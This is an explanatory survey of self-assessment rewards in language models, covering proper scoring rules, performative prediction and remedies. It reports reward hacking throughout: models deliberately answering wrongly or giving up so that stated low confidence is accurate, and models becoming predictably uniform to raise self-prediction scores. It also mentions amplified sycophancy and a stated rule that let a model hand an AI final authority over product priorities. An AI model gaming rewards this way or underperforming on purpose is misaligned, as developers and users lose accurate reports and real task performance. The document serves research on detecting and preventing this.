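# Self-Fulfilling Self-Prediction and the Gaming of Self-Assessment Rewards in Language Models

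## What a self-assessment reward is, and the two ways to earn it

A language model is a program that writes text by assigning probabilities to possible continuations and drawing from them. Developers first train the model on a large body of text and then on particular tasks, often by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output, some procedure gives that output a numerical reward, and training makes well-rewarded outputs more likely. Usually the reward depends only on the output, such as whether the answer to an arithmetic problem is right. A self-assessment reward also depends on a statement the model makes about itself, and is higher the better that statement matches what the model does or gets right.

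Accurate statements of this kind are useful in practice. Users rely more on answers given with more confidence, an auditor would rather ask a model how it treats a class of requests than test it on thousands of them, and a model that can find the errors in its own proof has a chance of fixing them.

The trouble with these rewards starts with how reinforcement learning updates a model. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common algorithm, the developer samples several outputs for the same prompt and compares each reward with the group average. Training then pushes the model toward outputs above the average and away from those below it, in proportion to their relative reward (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). The push applies to the whole output, whatever made it score well. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) shows that this process follows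 the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. For any fixed trait of an output, the change in its average level over one training step equals the covariance between the trait and the factor by which the step multiplied the output's probability. Traits that tend to appear in highly rewarded outputs therefore spread, even if the reward takes no account of them.

### Predicting, stating confidence, judging

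Self-assessment rewards come in three kinds. One rewards self-prediction, a model's statement of what it would do on a given input or in a given kind of situation. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model, how it handles requests that encourage discrimination. It answered that it would not respond to them, but then complied when a user asked for an argument that people should ignore non-western thinkers. A self-prediction reward should close this gap between what a model says it would do and what it does. In their method, the model writes a rule about its own conduct in response to one prompt, then answers a concrete request in a separate prompt without seeing the rule. A panel of language-model judges scores whether the answer fits the rule, and that score is the reward.

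The next kind of reward scores a model's stated confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that rewarding only correctness treats a lucky guess and a well-founded answer alike, which encourages overconfident guessing. They had a model write its estimated probability of being right next to each answer. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared gap between the stated probability and that 1 or 0.

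In the remaining kind, the model judges its own work. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that a model asked to write a mathematical proof and assess it in one go tended to call the proof correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. They therefore trained the model to write a proof followed by a critique and a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. The verifier's score for the proof determines 76% of the total reward. The other 24% depends on how close the model's own score is to the verifier's and on whether the critique is sound.

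In all these cases, one model produces both the statement and the behavior or work it describes. The reward rises whether the statement moves toward the behavior or the behavior moves toward the statement. For example, the training update of Pres and colleagues has one term that adjusts the rule and one that adjusts the response, both multiplied by the same agreement score. They point out that a model that claims to refuse every request, and does refuse every request, is perfectly consistent. They had to add further terms to the training to keep their model away from that solution.

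### Proper scoring rules

Some formulas reward only the honest route, and meteorologists were the first to need them. A forecast of a 70% chance of rain is neither right nor wrong on any single day, and a poorly chosen score encourages exaggeration. Suppose the penalty is the absolute difference between the forecast q and the outcome, which is 1 for rain and 0 for a dry day. If the true chance of rain is 0.7, the average penalty is 0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q, or 0.7 − 0.4q. This is smallest at q = 1, so the forecaster does best by announcing certain rain.

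A proper scoring rule removes this temptation. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Glenn Brier, in 1950, with the first attempt at a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". A rule is proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the true probability, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse one. Two strictly proper rules matter most here, both written as penalties, so that lower is better:

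- Brier score: (q − y)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.
- Logarithmic score: −log q if the event happens, −log(1 − q) if it does not.

The Brier penalty never exceeds 1, but the logarithmic penalty grows without limit as the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome approaches zero.

The expected Brier penalty takes only a few lines to work out. Let the event have probability p and let the forecast be q. With probability p the event happens and the penalty is (1 − q)²; with probability 1 − p it does not, and the penalty is q². The average is

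p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The term (q − p)² is the penalty for misreporting. It is zero only when q = p, which proves that the Brier score is strictly proper. The other term, p(1 − p), is the expected penalty for an honest and perfectly informed forecaster. It depends only on how uncertain the event is, and equals 0.25 at p = 0.5, 0.09 at p = 0.9, and 0 at p = 0 or p = 1.

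Someone forecasting rain cannot change p(1 − p), because it depends only on the weather. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) point out that proper scoring rules reward accurate reports on the assumption that predictions cannot influence outcomes. When predictions can influence outcomes, a strictly proper rule may reward an expert for manipulating the world, as Chan (2022) shows in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*. A language model that forecasts its own output is an extreme case, since the same parameters produce the forecast and the event.

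For any given behavior, the honest forecast earns the most reward, but some behaviors earn more than others even when the forecast is honest. Choosing a different proper rule doesn't remove this difference. The logarithmic score has the same shape, with an honest expected penalty of about 0.69 at p = 0.5 (in natural logarithms) and 0 at either end. Waghmare and Ziegel call this quantity the entropy of the scoring rule and prove that it is strictly concave for every strictly proper rule. For a yes-or-no event, this means that its graph against p always bulges upward, so some behaviors must score better than others. A designer can tilt the curve by adding a bonus when the event happens. The bonus changes which behavior scores best without changing the best forecast for each behavior, and rewards that combine confidence with correctness use this effect.

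### A cat or a dog

Suppose one prompt asks a model to say either "cat" or "dog", and another asks it for the probability that it would say "cat". A varied model says each word half of the time, and a cat-only model always says "cat". The derivation above gives each model's expected Brier penalty with a good self-prediction and with a bad one.

| Model | True chance of "cat" (p) | Predicted chance (q) | Cost of misprediction, (q − p)² | Cost of varied behavior, p(1 − p) | Total |
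|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Varied | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Cat-only | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Cat-only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both models are exactly right about themselves, but the varied model, which predicts 0.5, receives a penalty of 0.25, while the cat-only model, which predicts 1, receives none. The cat-only model has no more self-knowledge; its behavior is just easier to predict. The two middle rows are perhaps a bigger problem for anyone reading results, because a model with perfect self-knowledge and a model that is badly wrong about itself receive the same score.

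Reinforcement learning tends to move a model from the varied behavior to the uniform one, even if the model does no planning. Suppose a model names a cat 60% of the time and correctly predicts 0.6. When it names a cat, the penalty is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16, and when it names a dog, the penalty is 0.6² = 0.36. Because "cat" has the lower penalty, training makes it more likely. If the rate and the prediction both rise to 70%, the penalties are 0.09 and 0.49, so the push toward "cat" is stronger. In general, if q is the predicted probability of a cat, the penalties differ by 2q − 1. The difference is zero only at an even split, and a small chance deviation is enough to upset that balance.

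### What can lie behind a better score

A rise in a self-assessment score can thus have more than one cause, and it is worth keeping three apart.

The model may have gained self-knowledge, meaning that its statements have moved closer to behavior that did not change. An experiment by Pres and colleagues is close to a clean example. They trained a model to produce flips of named coins, each with its own hidden bias toward heads. For half of the 100 coins, the model saw only example flips, never the bias. When asked for the biases of 40 of these coins, it did badly. The R² between stated and true bias was −0.40, where 1 is a perfect match and a value below 0 is worse than guessing the average. The researchers then rewarded the model for stating biases that fitted its own flips, and updated only the statements. R² rose to 0.60. The researchers had fixed the true biases in advance, so no change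 in the model's flipping could have brought them closer to the statements.

A model can also score better by changing its behavior, because the reward itself favors behavior that is easy to describe. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) warns that rewarding predictions in this way would train a model toward actions that are easy to predict rather than those its developers want. *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems* (2024) similarly proposes that a network learning to model itself partly learns to make itself easier to model. The effect can be drastic when the model states its confidence. The event it predicts is then "my answer is right", and p(1 − p) is zero whether the model is always right or always wrong, though being always wrong is much easier.

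Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 (3B) Instruct, on mathematics problems. The model solved 95% of the easy problems when rewarded for correctness, but only 0.03% when the Brier score was the only reward and 0.01% when the logarithmic score was. They call this confidence reward hacking, in which the model answers wrongly or gives up on purpose so that a low stated confidence is accurate. Under rewards that permit this, the model gave answers such as "Unknown" with confidence 0.

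Their result also shows why researchers describe stated confidence with two separate properties. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right at that confidence. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that gets everything wrong and always states 0 is perfectly calibrated, and it has no right answers left to separate from the wrong ones. (The usual measure of calibration, which sorts answers into bins by confidence, has the further weakness that a constant number can satisfy it.)

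Behavior can also change as a side effect of training, even when the training objective doesn't favor the change. Soubki and colleagues gave a model with half a billion parameters multiple-choice arithmetic questions along with a suggested answer, and rewarded only correct answers. When the suggestions were right at least half of the time during training, the resulting models followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test, because following suggestions had often led to correct answers. Such a model would also be much easier to predict on these questions, since the suggestion nearly determines its answer, although training never rewarded predictability.

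The same can happen without reinforcement learning. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) finetuned models to predict their own behavior, using records of that behavior as the correct answers. On a test of demographic bias in decisions, the correlation between Llama-3.3-70B's self-reports and its behavior rose by 0.218. The correlation between its behavior and a forecast based only on the average behavior of other models also rose, by 0.126. So more than half of the apparent gain in self-knowledge came with Llama's behavior becoming more typical of other models.

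Incentives and side effects call for different responses from a designer. Changing the reward can remove an incentive, for example by adjusting only the model's statements and not rewarding its behavior for agreeing with them. The behavior may still change as a side effect, because it shares parameters with the statements. To detect this, the designer has to measure the trained model's behavior again (re-elicitation) and compare its statements with the new measurements instead of the old ones.

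## Rewarding a model for predicting what it then does

To train a model to describe its own behavior, a developer can collect a prediction and an answer from it and reward it when they match. How strongly that reward affects the answers depends on how the developer collects and compares the two. The developer can keep the prediction visible to the model while it answers, ask for the prediction and the answer in separate prompts, or compare the prediction with recorded answers from a frozen copy of the model.

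### Where the reward reaches the behavior

Suppose a single prompt asks the model to announce which animal it will name and then to name one. The reward covers the whole text, so reinforcement learning strengthens the announcement and the answer together, and the model need only learn to do what it has just written. The varied model from the cat-and-dog example can announce "cat" or "dog" at random, follow the announcement, and be right every time, while staying as varied as before across conversations. Training has taught it to carry out a plan, but nothing about its own habits that would help it tell an auditor in a fresh conversation how often it says "cat".

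Pres and colleagues removed this shortcut in the Self-CTRL experiments by having the same model write the rule and the response in separate prompts, so neither text could copy the other. For each update on safety-related requests, they sampled eight candidate rules and eight candidate responses. They scored each rule against the model's most probable response, and each response against the model's most probable rule. A response that fits what the model usually claims about itself therefore gets a higher reward than one that doesn't, and training makes it more likely. The model doesn't see the rule when it responds, but the scoring still carries information from one prompt to the other.

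With a frozen target, the developer records the answers of one fixed copy and rewards a second copy for predicting them. The second copy cannot alter the record, so it gains no reward by changing its own behavior. The training can still change that behavior as a side effect, as Blandfort and Pawar observed after one round of training on records.

### When predictability outweighs the task

A small example shows how much weight on self-prediction is too much. A writing assistant suggests names for characters, and readers like variety. Varied suggestions earn a task reward of 1.0, and the model predicts its own suggestion correctly half of the time. If it always suggests the same name, the task reward falls to 0.9, but every prediction is correct. Let the total reward be the task reward plus w times the share of correct predictions:

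- Varied suggestions: 1.0 + 0.5w
- Uniform suggestions: 0.9 + w

Uniform suggestions earn more when 0.9 + w exceeds 1.0 + 0.5w, or when w is above 0.2. This threshold is the task reward lost (0.1) divided by the predictability gained (0.5). On tasks where variety matters only a little, a small weight is therefore enough to favor uniformity. If uniformity lowered task reward by only 0.01, for example, any weight above 0.02 would favor it.

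Training moves in small steps, so it also matters whether each step toward always giving the same answer raises the total reward. Suppose the model chooses between two names and gives its favorite with probability p, and the task reward falls linearly from 1.0 at p = 0.5 to 0.9 at p = 1. A model that always predicts its favorite is right with probability p. Raising p by 0.01 lowers the task reward by 0.002 and adds 0.01w in prediction reward, so every step raises the total if w is above 0.2.

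The Brier score, which is a proper score, instead gives some protection to a model that starts out balanced, but none to a model with a clear favorite. With an honest prediction, the varied model's total is 1.0 − 0.25w and the uniform model's is 0.9, so the uniform model scores higher once w exceeds 0.4. But the penalty p(1 − p) is flat at its peak, so the first step away from an even split loses task reward and gains almost nothing. At w = 1, the incentive toward uniformity is stronger than the task reward only when the favorite already gets more than 60% of the suggestions. Below that share the model returns to variety, and above it the model moves toward suggesting only one name.

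### Forecasts that change their own outcome

The same problem arises wherever people act on forecasts. Researchers call it performative prediction: the forecast influences the outcome that later decides its score. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper whose AI publishes the probability of a run on a bank. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the published probability is q, the actual probability of a run becomes

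f(q) = q − 1.5(q − 0.1)(q − 0.6)(q − 0.9).

A forecast is a fixed point if it is true once it has had its effect, so that f(q) = q. This bank has three fixed points, at 10%, 60% and 90%. All three are equally honest, but the expected Brier penalty, q(1 − q), is 0.09 at 10% and 90% and 0.24 at 60%. The score therefore favors the two fixed points with low entropy equally, although the bank will probably survive at one and probably fail at the other.

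The newspaper gets its best expected score by announcing a run with certainty rather than publishing any of the three forecasts. The announcement raises the actual probability to 94.6%, so the expected penalty is only 0.054. The forecast with the best expected score, counting its own influence on the outcome, is called performatively optimal. Here it overstates the danger and makes a run more likely than any honest forecast would.

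Slightly exaggerating a forecast from a fixed point generally increases the reward. If the exaggeration is a small amount d, the penalty for misreporting grows with d², because it is the squared gap between forecast and outcome. The outcome moves in proportion to d, and the uncertainty penalty falls with it, so for small d the gain is larger than the added misreporting penalty. The exceptions are forecasts that don't influence the outcome and forecasts at 50%, where the uncertainty penalty is flat.

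Oesterheld and colleagues prove two versions of this result. First, for any strictly proper scoring rule and any fixed point strictly between 0 and 1, some pattern of influence makes that point the only honest forecast but lets a dishonest one score better. Second, under mild conditions, if a smooth pattern of influence is drawn at random, the best-scoring (performatively optimal) forecast is almost surely not a fixed point unless it lies at the edge of the range. They also bound the error. For the Brier score and a yes-or-no event, if moving the forecast by one percentage point moves the true probability by at most 0.2 points, the best-scoring forecast can be wrong by up to 10 points. Their simulations reached the bound when the influence was moderate.

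For yes-or-no events, if the forecast's influence has a known limit, a designer can choose a proper scoring rule that brings the best forecast as close to a fixed point as desired. But accuracy then matters exponentially more at some probabilities than at others, so a model trained with such a rule might forecast badly where accuracy matters least. Chan also constructs simple rules that deter manipulation, in a model where the user can audit the expert. With three or more possible outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no proper rule can reduce the error below a minimum that rises with the forecast's influence. This matters for language models, whose answers usually have far more than two possible forms. A developer could ask only yes-or-no questions, such as whether the model would refuse, but the rule for yes-or-no events still favors the highest or the lowest fixed point when there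 are several.

The three training arrangements fit this theory. When the model acts with its prediction in view and always complies, f(q) = q. Every forecast is then a fixed point, so the model can be honest whatever it predicts, and the score rewards only confidence. When the model predicts and acts in separate prompts, its predictions influence its behavior through the weights over many training steps. With a frozen target, f is constant, and a proper score rewards honest forecasts as usual.

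Oesterheld and colleagues show that a forecaster can reach a fixed point without preferring fixed points that are easier to predict. Their procedure holds the outcome distribution still while improving the forecast, then updates the distribution, and repeats. For the bank, a first forecast of 50% leads to an actual probability of 47.6%, the next forecast falls too, and the process ends at 10%. A first forecast of 70% ends at 90%. The starting forecast determines the endpoint, and no step selects for the better-scoring outcome. A frozen target that the developer refreshes between rounds works in much the same way.

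The forum post *Predictors as Agents* originally argued that any sufficiently powerful predictor would steer the world toward whichever fixed point it could predict best. Its author later withdrew the argument. Suppose a model gives 70% probability to self-fulfilling prediction A and 30% to B, and B is easier to predict well. The outcomes then also occur in a ratio of 70 to 30, and a model that learns to match them keeps that ratio. The retraction is sound for training that fits predictions to observed outcomes. Reinforcement learning on the score instead increases B's share, because the samples that led to B score above the group average.

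### Four routes to exploiting influence, and a competitive score

Leaving the prediction's influence out of the gradient doesn't guarantee that a model will ignore it. Rubi Hudson, in *Joint Scoring Rules*, identifies four routes by which a predictor may come to exploit its influence anyway:

- The model searches over possible predictions and picks the one with the best expected score.
- Some pressure other than gradient descent, such as selection within a population of models or economic competition, favors predictors that shape outcomes.
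- A model trained only on historical data carries its habits into a setting where its predictions have effects.
- Developers create powerful models by a process that does not rely on gradient updates.

Rewarding a model for predicting its current behavior needs none of these routes, because the reward already depends on that behavior. Selection still matters when the developer blocks the direct path. Self-CTRL, for example, kept the checkpoint with the highest agreement score on validation prompts. This can favor a model whose behavior has become easier to describe, as well as one whose descriptions have improved, even if the gradient acted only on the descriptions.

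A hospital example from Hudson's paper shows how exploitation can harm patients. An intensive care unit gives extra care to any patient whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without extra care and a 20% risk with it. The best-scoring prediction is exactly 70%, which does not trigger the extra care. The patient's risk then stays at 90%, and the expected Brier penalty is 0.13. A prediction slightly above 70% would trigger the care and lower the risk to 20%, but the predictor would incur a larger penalty of about 0.41.

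Hudson responds by making predictors compete. The decision maker asks each predictor what would happen under every available action, then chooses an action. Each predictor's reward is its own score minus the average score of the others. An action with an easily predicted result raises everyone's score equally, so no predictor gains by steering toward it. Hudson proves that honesty is an equilibrium when there are at least two predictors who know the true probabilities and a suitable rule for choosing between their reports. In every equilibrium, the decision maker picks the action she would prefer if she knew the truth. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones can achieve this.

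Hudson also tested the idea in a small simulated world with eight actions and eight outcomes, deliberately passing the gradient through the predictions' effect on the decision. Models trained on the ordinary score became more accurate about the chosen action and less accurate about the rest, and the decision maker's results stopped improving early. Competition between two versions of the same model prevented this. In a model that had already learned to manipulate, competition between two slightly different versions eliminated the manipulation faster than removing the incentive did.

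The proof does not carry over directly to self-prediction, because it assumes that someone other than the predictors chooses the action. Suppose two copies of the animal-naming model predict "cat", one with probability 0.5 and the other with 0.9. While the model names each animal half of the time, the second copy's penalty is worse, at 0.41 against 0.25. If the model switches to "cat" every time, the second copy's penalty falls to 0.01 and it beats the first copy by 0.24. Competition removes the reward for being easy to predict, but as long as the copies disagree, a copy that controls the behavior can still increase its reward by making its own forecast come true.

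### Testing the remedies

**Hiding the prediction.** Separate prompts stop the model from reading its prediction and obeying it. Self-CTRL shows that training can still make the model easier to predict, even when the copy that answers never sees a prediction. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, forecast whether the model would refuse each of 400 borderline requests, without seeing the model's stated rule. Its forecasts were right about 73.0% of the time for the original model and 78.5% of the time after training that updated only the responses.

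Pres and colleagues suggest that the original rules were vague, so training the model's responses to fit them pushed it toward a generic cautious assistant. They report how much reading the model's rule improves the outside predictor's forecasts, as a share of the largest possible improvement. The response-trained model scored −0.29, meaning that its rules made the forecasts worse.

Hiding the prediction resembles the method in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025), which makes forecasting well defined by conditioning the forecast on whatever carries its influence, as climate scientists forecast temperatures separately for each emissions scenario. Within one conversation, the prediction influences the model through the visible text, so removing that text is enough. Using separate prompts doesn't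 block the influence across training steps, because it passes through the model's weights, which the prompts share.

**Rewarding only the prediction.** The same experiments gave much more encouraging results when Pres and colleagues updated only the rules. The outside predictor's accuracy without the rule was 73.0% before the update and 73.2% after. The benefit of reading the rule rose from −0.09 to 0.81, which implies about 95% accuracy with the rule. Gemini also wrote new requests that the model should refuse under each rule. The original model refused 36% of them, and the model with retrained rules refused 92%. Because accuracy without the rule barely changed, these gains came from the rules.

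The method still has two problems. First, rule-only training changed the responses somewhat, even though they received no reward. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, the model complied less often after this training, though the drop was smaller than after response training. Second, the model's stated rules can agree with its responses in ways that don't help an auditor. In early versions of the method, the model often ended up stating the rule "be safe" for every kind of request. Later rules were more specific but sometimes listed only extreme harms. One rule for requests about human control over AI excluded little beyond unrelated matters such as credit card hacking. The model then wrote a company policy that gave an AI assistant final authority over product priorities and still received the highest score for consistency.

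A developer can rule out changes in behavior by freezing the acting model and training something else to predict it. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) compared a separately trained copy of a reasoning model with a small prediction module attached to the frozen original, and the copy forecast the original's behavior far better. The copy is useful to an auditor, but training it does not make the original model any better at predicting itself.

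Scoring a model's self-predictions against a fixed record of its past behavior removes the incentive to change that behavior, but the record can go out of date. If training shifts the behavior, a model that has learned the record perfectly will be wrong about itself. An experiment in *Introspective Coupling* (2026) suggests that this problem is less serious than it sounds. Researchers trained a model on fixed explanations and mixed in other training data that changed its behavior. Without any new supervision, the model's explanations came to fit its new behavior better than its original behavior. Explanations may not follow every change, and the only way to find out is to measure the trained model again.

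To limit drift from the original model's behavior, Pres and colleagues sampled one answer per prompt from that model and penalized the trained model for making the answer less likely. This kind of penalty is well suited to preventing collapse because it grows without limit as the trained model's probability of giving a sampled answer approaches zero.

The penalty prevents total uniformity, but it may still let the model become much more uniform. In the example of the assistant choosing between two names, let w = 1 and the score be the share of correct predictions. If the penalty has a weight of 0.1, the value that Pres and colleagues used for their safety rules, the total reward is highest when the model suggests its favorite name 94% of the time, up from 50% originally. A larger weight would hold the model closer to its starting point, but it would also hinder changes that the developer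 wants.

The bonus can reward the model only for predicting itself better than an outside predictor does. If the outsider can also predict uniform behavior easily, the model gains nothing by becoming uniform. In the example, subtracting the outsider's accuracy from the model's own gives 0.5 − 0.5 for varied suggestions and 1 − 1 for uniform ones, so the bonus is zero either way. Only the task reward then differs, so varied suggestions score higher for any value of w. This only works if the outsider has seen enough recent answers to know the favorite name.

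*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) uses a version of this idea in training. A model reasons in writing and answers a question. A second model, the simulator, reads the reasoning and predicts the first model's answer to a related question. Another prediction uses the first model's original answer but not its reasoning. Training weights each example by whether the reasoning helped or misled the simulator.

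In some tests, Hase and Potts inserted a hint into a question, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and used the same question without the hint as the related question. Across four datasets, the simulator's combined score for identifying hint-driven answers and recognizing the others rose by 31 to 48 points. Predictions made without the reasoning hardly changed, so the improvement came from the reasoning. In other tests, a language model wrote new related questions. On two of four datasets, one on everyday moral judgments and one on law, better predictions without the reasoning accounted for the gain. The model's answers had become more consistent, but its reasoning was no more informative. To keep the model's behavior stable, Hase and Potts had mixed its existing answers to related questions into the training data. They did so for 80% of the questions in the hint tests but only 20% in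 the others, which may partly explain the difference in results.

The bonus could also reward a model for having habits that only it understands, when an auditor needs habits that outsiders can understand. Suppose the assistant chooses names by a private rule, perhaps based on the first letter of the request. If it predicts itself perfectly while the outside predictor is right only half of the time, it earns an extra 0.5w. A stronger outside predictor would shrink this advantage.

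**Paying only for the error.** Boeken and colleagues go back to the two parts of the Brier penalty, the squared error (q − p)² and the uncertainty p(1 − p), and remove the second. Nobody knows p, but it is possible to estimate the error without bias from repeated samples. Suppose a model gives n answers, at least two, and a share m of them are "cat". The estimate is

(m − q)² − m(1 − m)/(n − 1).

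If the varied model honestly predicts 0.5 and gives two sampled answers, the answers match half of the time, for an estimate of 0.25, and differ the other half, for an estimate of −0.25. The average is zero, the same as for a cat-only model that predicts 1. Sampling several answers to one prompt is easy with a language model, so this remedy suits self-prediction better than most forecasting problems, where each outcome occurs only once.

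The correction removes the reward for being predictable, but the model can still improve its score by changing either its prediction or its behavior. If it predicts a 0.9 chance of saying "cat" but says it half of the time, it can lower its error by predicting 0.5 or by saying "cat" more often. Using this score to update only the prediction prevents the second change, apart from side effects through the shared weights.

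### When conforming is what the developer wants

People also act in line with their own predictions, sometimes to good effect. Steven Sherman described this pattern in *On the Self-Erasing Nature of Errors of Prediction* (1980). Callers asked one group of people to predict whether they would agree to spend three hours collecting money for the American Cancer Society, and nearly half said yes. When another caller later asked them to do it, 31% agreed, compared with 4% of people who had made no prediction. People overestimated how willing they would otherwise have been to help, but making the prediction removed much of the error.

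Later research on this question-behavior effect has been mixed. In *Increasing Voting Behavior by Asking People If They Expect to Vote* (Greenwald et al., 1987), 87% of students who had predicted whether they would vote did vote, compared with 62% of those who had not. *Self-Prophecy Effects and Voter Turnout* (Smith, Gerber and Orlich, 2003) repeated the study with a much larger sample and found no increase. A meta-analysis, *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood et al., 2016), found a small average effect of about a quarter of a standard deviation. These human studies are weaker evidence about language models than the training experiments are.

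A commitment is meant to guide what a model does. If a model says it won't help with weapons and then does, most developers would rather change the behavior than the statement. Response training in Self-CTRL did this well. It cut the share of successful HarmBench attacks from 15.0% to 0.5% and kept accuracy on a general knowledge test within about two points of the original, though refusals of harmless requests rose to 10%. Updating rules and responses together gave a compromise, with 3.5% of attacks succeeding and a benefit of 0.66 from reading the rule.

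Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) make a general case for this kind of training in *Position*. They argue that a model's descriptions of itself can guide improvements in its behavior, and that a model able to explain itself consistently would be worth having even if it were somewhat less accurate, because people could audit it. They acknowledge that the training could make a model cautious about everything, and propose training for helpfulness at the same time or applying consistency training late with a limit on drift. They also cite evidence that consistency training can amplify sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users, in models that researchers had built to study such flaws. Consistency training makes a model more like its description of itself or strengthens its existing tendencies, whether or not these are good.

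It is also unclear how much the stated rules contributed. Pres and colleagues trained a comparison model whose judge saw only the response and assessed whether the model would endorse it. This model behaved slightly more consistently with its own stated rules than the one trained on explicit rules, and the outside predictor forecast its behavior even more accurately, at 81.5%. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from a general sense of good conduct that the model already had.

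Anthropic set a related goal in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. It wants Claude to behave the same way whether or not anyone is testing it, and to be open about how it expects to behave. A model can do both and still vary its behavior across situations. For example, it can write a different story every time while following the same principles whether or not it is observed.

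Making a model's behavior match its commitment is therefore easiest to justify when the developer chooses the commitment first, checks that it is specific and worth keeping, and trains the model to keep it. The developer should count the result as a change in behavior rather than a gain in self-knowledge.

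## Training a model on a record of its own behavior

To avoid rewarding a model for conforming to its own predictions, a developer can train it without rewards. The developer records what the model does, then fine-tunes it, which means training it further on example prompts and answers. Here the prompts are questions about the model, and the answers come from the record. Because those answers are fixed, the model gains nothing by acting differently. Training can still change its behavior as a side effect, though, so the record may be out of date by the end.

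### From answers to training examples

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, set out the recipe that later studies follow:

1. Give the model a prompt and keep its most probable answer. It might complete "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji".
2. Extract a property of the answer, such as its second letter, "u".
3. Write a hypothetical question that quotes the prompt and asks for the second letter of the answer the model would give. The correct answer is "u".
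4. Fine-tune the model on thousands of such questions.
5. Ask the trained model hypothetical questions about new prompts, and compare each prediction with its answer to the same prompt in a separate conversation.

The researchers asked the model to predict a property of its answer because, if asked for the whole answer, it could ignore the hypothetical wording and respond to the quoted prompt. They also allowed no written reasoning before the prediction, so the model could not write out its answer and read the letter from it.

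The training set contained about 30,000 examples from six datasets, including Wikipedia sentences, lists of countries and dilemmas about making money. The test covered the same properties of the model's behavior but used six other datasets, such as lists of animals. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, predicted its own behavior correctly 32.6% of the time before training and 49.4% afterwards. Before this training, models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer to that type of question.

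In a second comparison, the researchers tested whether the examples alone could explain the gain by training another model on the same number and mix of examples of the first model's behavior. Llama 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, trained to predict Llama, was correct only 31.8% of the time, although it was the more capable model. In the reverse pairing, GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4% accuracy and Llama predicted GPT-4o with 36.6%. More data didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama leveled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. The older GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 points in predicting itself.

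Binder and colleagues suggest that a trained model internally works out what it would answer and then identifies the property it was asked about. Another of their results fits this idea. The training labels contained only the most probable answer, not how often the model would give others, yet when Llama predicted the second letter of the animal it would name, its predictions also matched the spread of its answers. The average error fell from 23.0 to 8.7, compared with 21.3 for the other model trained to predict Llama's answers.

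The failures also fit this explanation. Models could not predict the name of the main character in a story they would write, or the length of a response, perhaps because a long text is too much to work out before writing the first word. Llama predicted whether it would change its answer after a user asked "Are you sure?" with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behavior, did so with 76.5% accuracy. A model's advantage in predicting itself therefore depends on the property being predicted, and Llama had no advantage on this one, a kind of behavior that auditors care about.

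### When the behavior changes after training

Binder and colleagues noticed that the self-trained Llama behaved slightly differently from the original. They therefore trained GPT-4o on examples of the self-trained Llama's behavior, which both models later had to predict. If anything, this favored GPT-4o, because Llama had learned from examples of the original model's behavior.

The researchers also changed a model's behavior on purpose. They took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers to ordinary prompts from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The answers included no statements about behavior. On test prompts where GPT-4o's answer had changed, its predictions matched its new behavior 35.4% of the time and its old behavior 21.7% of the time.

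The conference poster for *Looking Inward* breaks this result down by property. Predictions of the third letter of an answer matched the new behavior slightly more often than the old, at 24.9% against 18.3%. Predictions of whether an answer took a particular ethical stance matched the new behavior 76.0% of the time and the old 24.0%. These last two figures add up to 100% because, when a yes-or-no property has changed, a prediction must match either the old behavior or the new. Random guessing would give 50% for each, so 76% is a clear sign that the predictions had changed along with the behavior.

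This held only for a modest change. When trained on more than 1,000 examples from Claude, the models began to lose their ability to predict themselves. Early tests suggested that mixing self-prediction examples into the later training reduces this decline, but the researchers left those examples out to keep the experiment simple.

The shift in GPT-4o's predictions could also be due to mode collapse, the loss of variety in a model's answers that fine-tuning often causes. If GPT-4o came to take the same ethical stance in nearly every dilemma, and its predictions shifted the same way, it would score well without any knowledge of particular answers.

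Binder and colleagues tested for this by matching entropy, a measure of how evenly answers are spread over the possibilities. They dropped test items until the answers were as varied after the change as before it, so that always guessing the most common answer worked equally well in both cases. GPT-4o still predicted its new behavior better than its old behavior. This rules out a gain that comes only from some answers becoming more common overall.

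Matching doesn't rule out answers becoming easier to predict from the prompt. Suppose a model must name the next animal in a list. Before training, it says "cat" for half of the lists and "dog" for the others, in no pattern an outsider could find. After training, it always repeats the last animal in the list, which is "cat" in half of the lists and "dog" in the other half. In both cases, the entropy is one bit and always guessing "cat" is right half of the time, so matching would change nothing. But after training, anyone who notices the habit can predict every answer.

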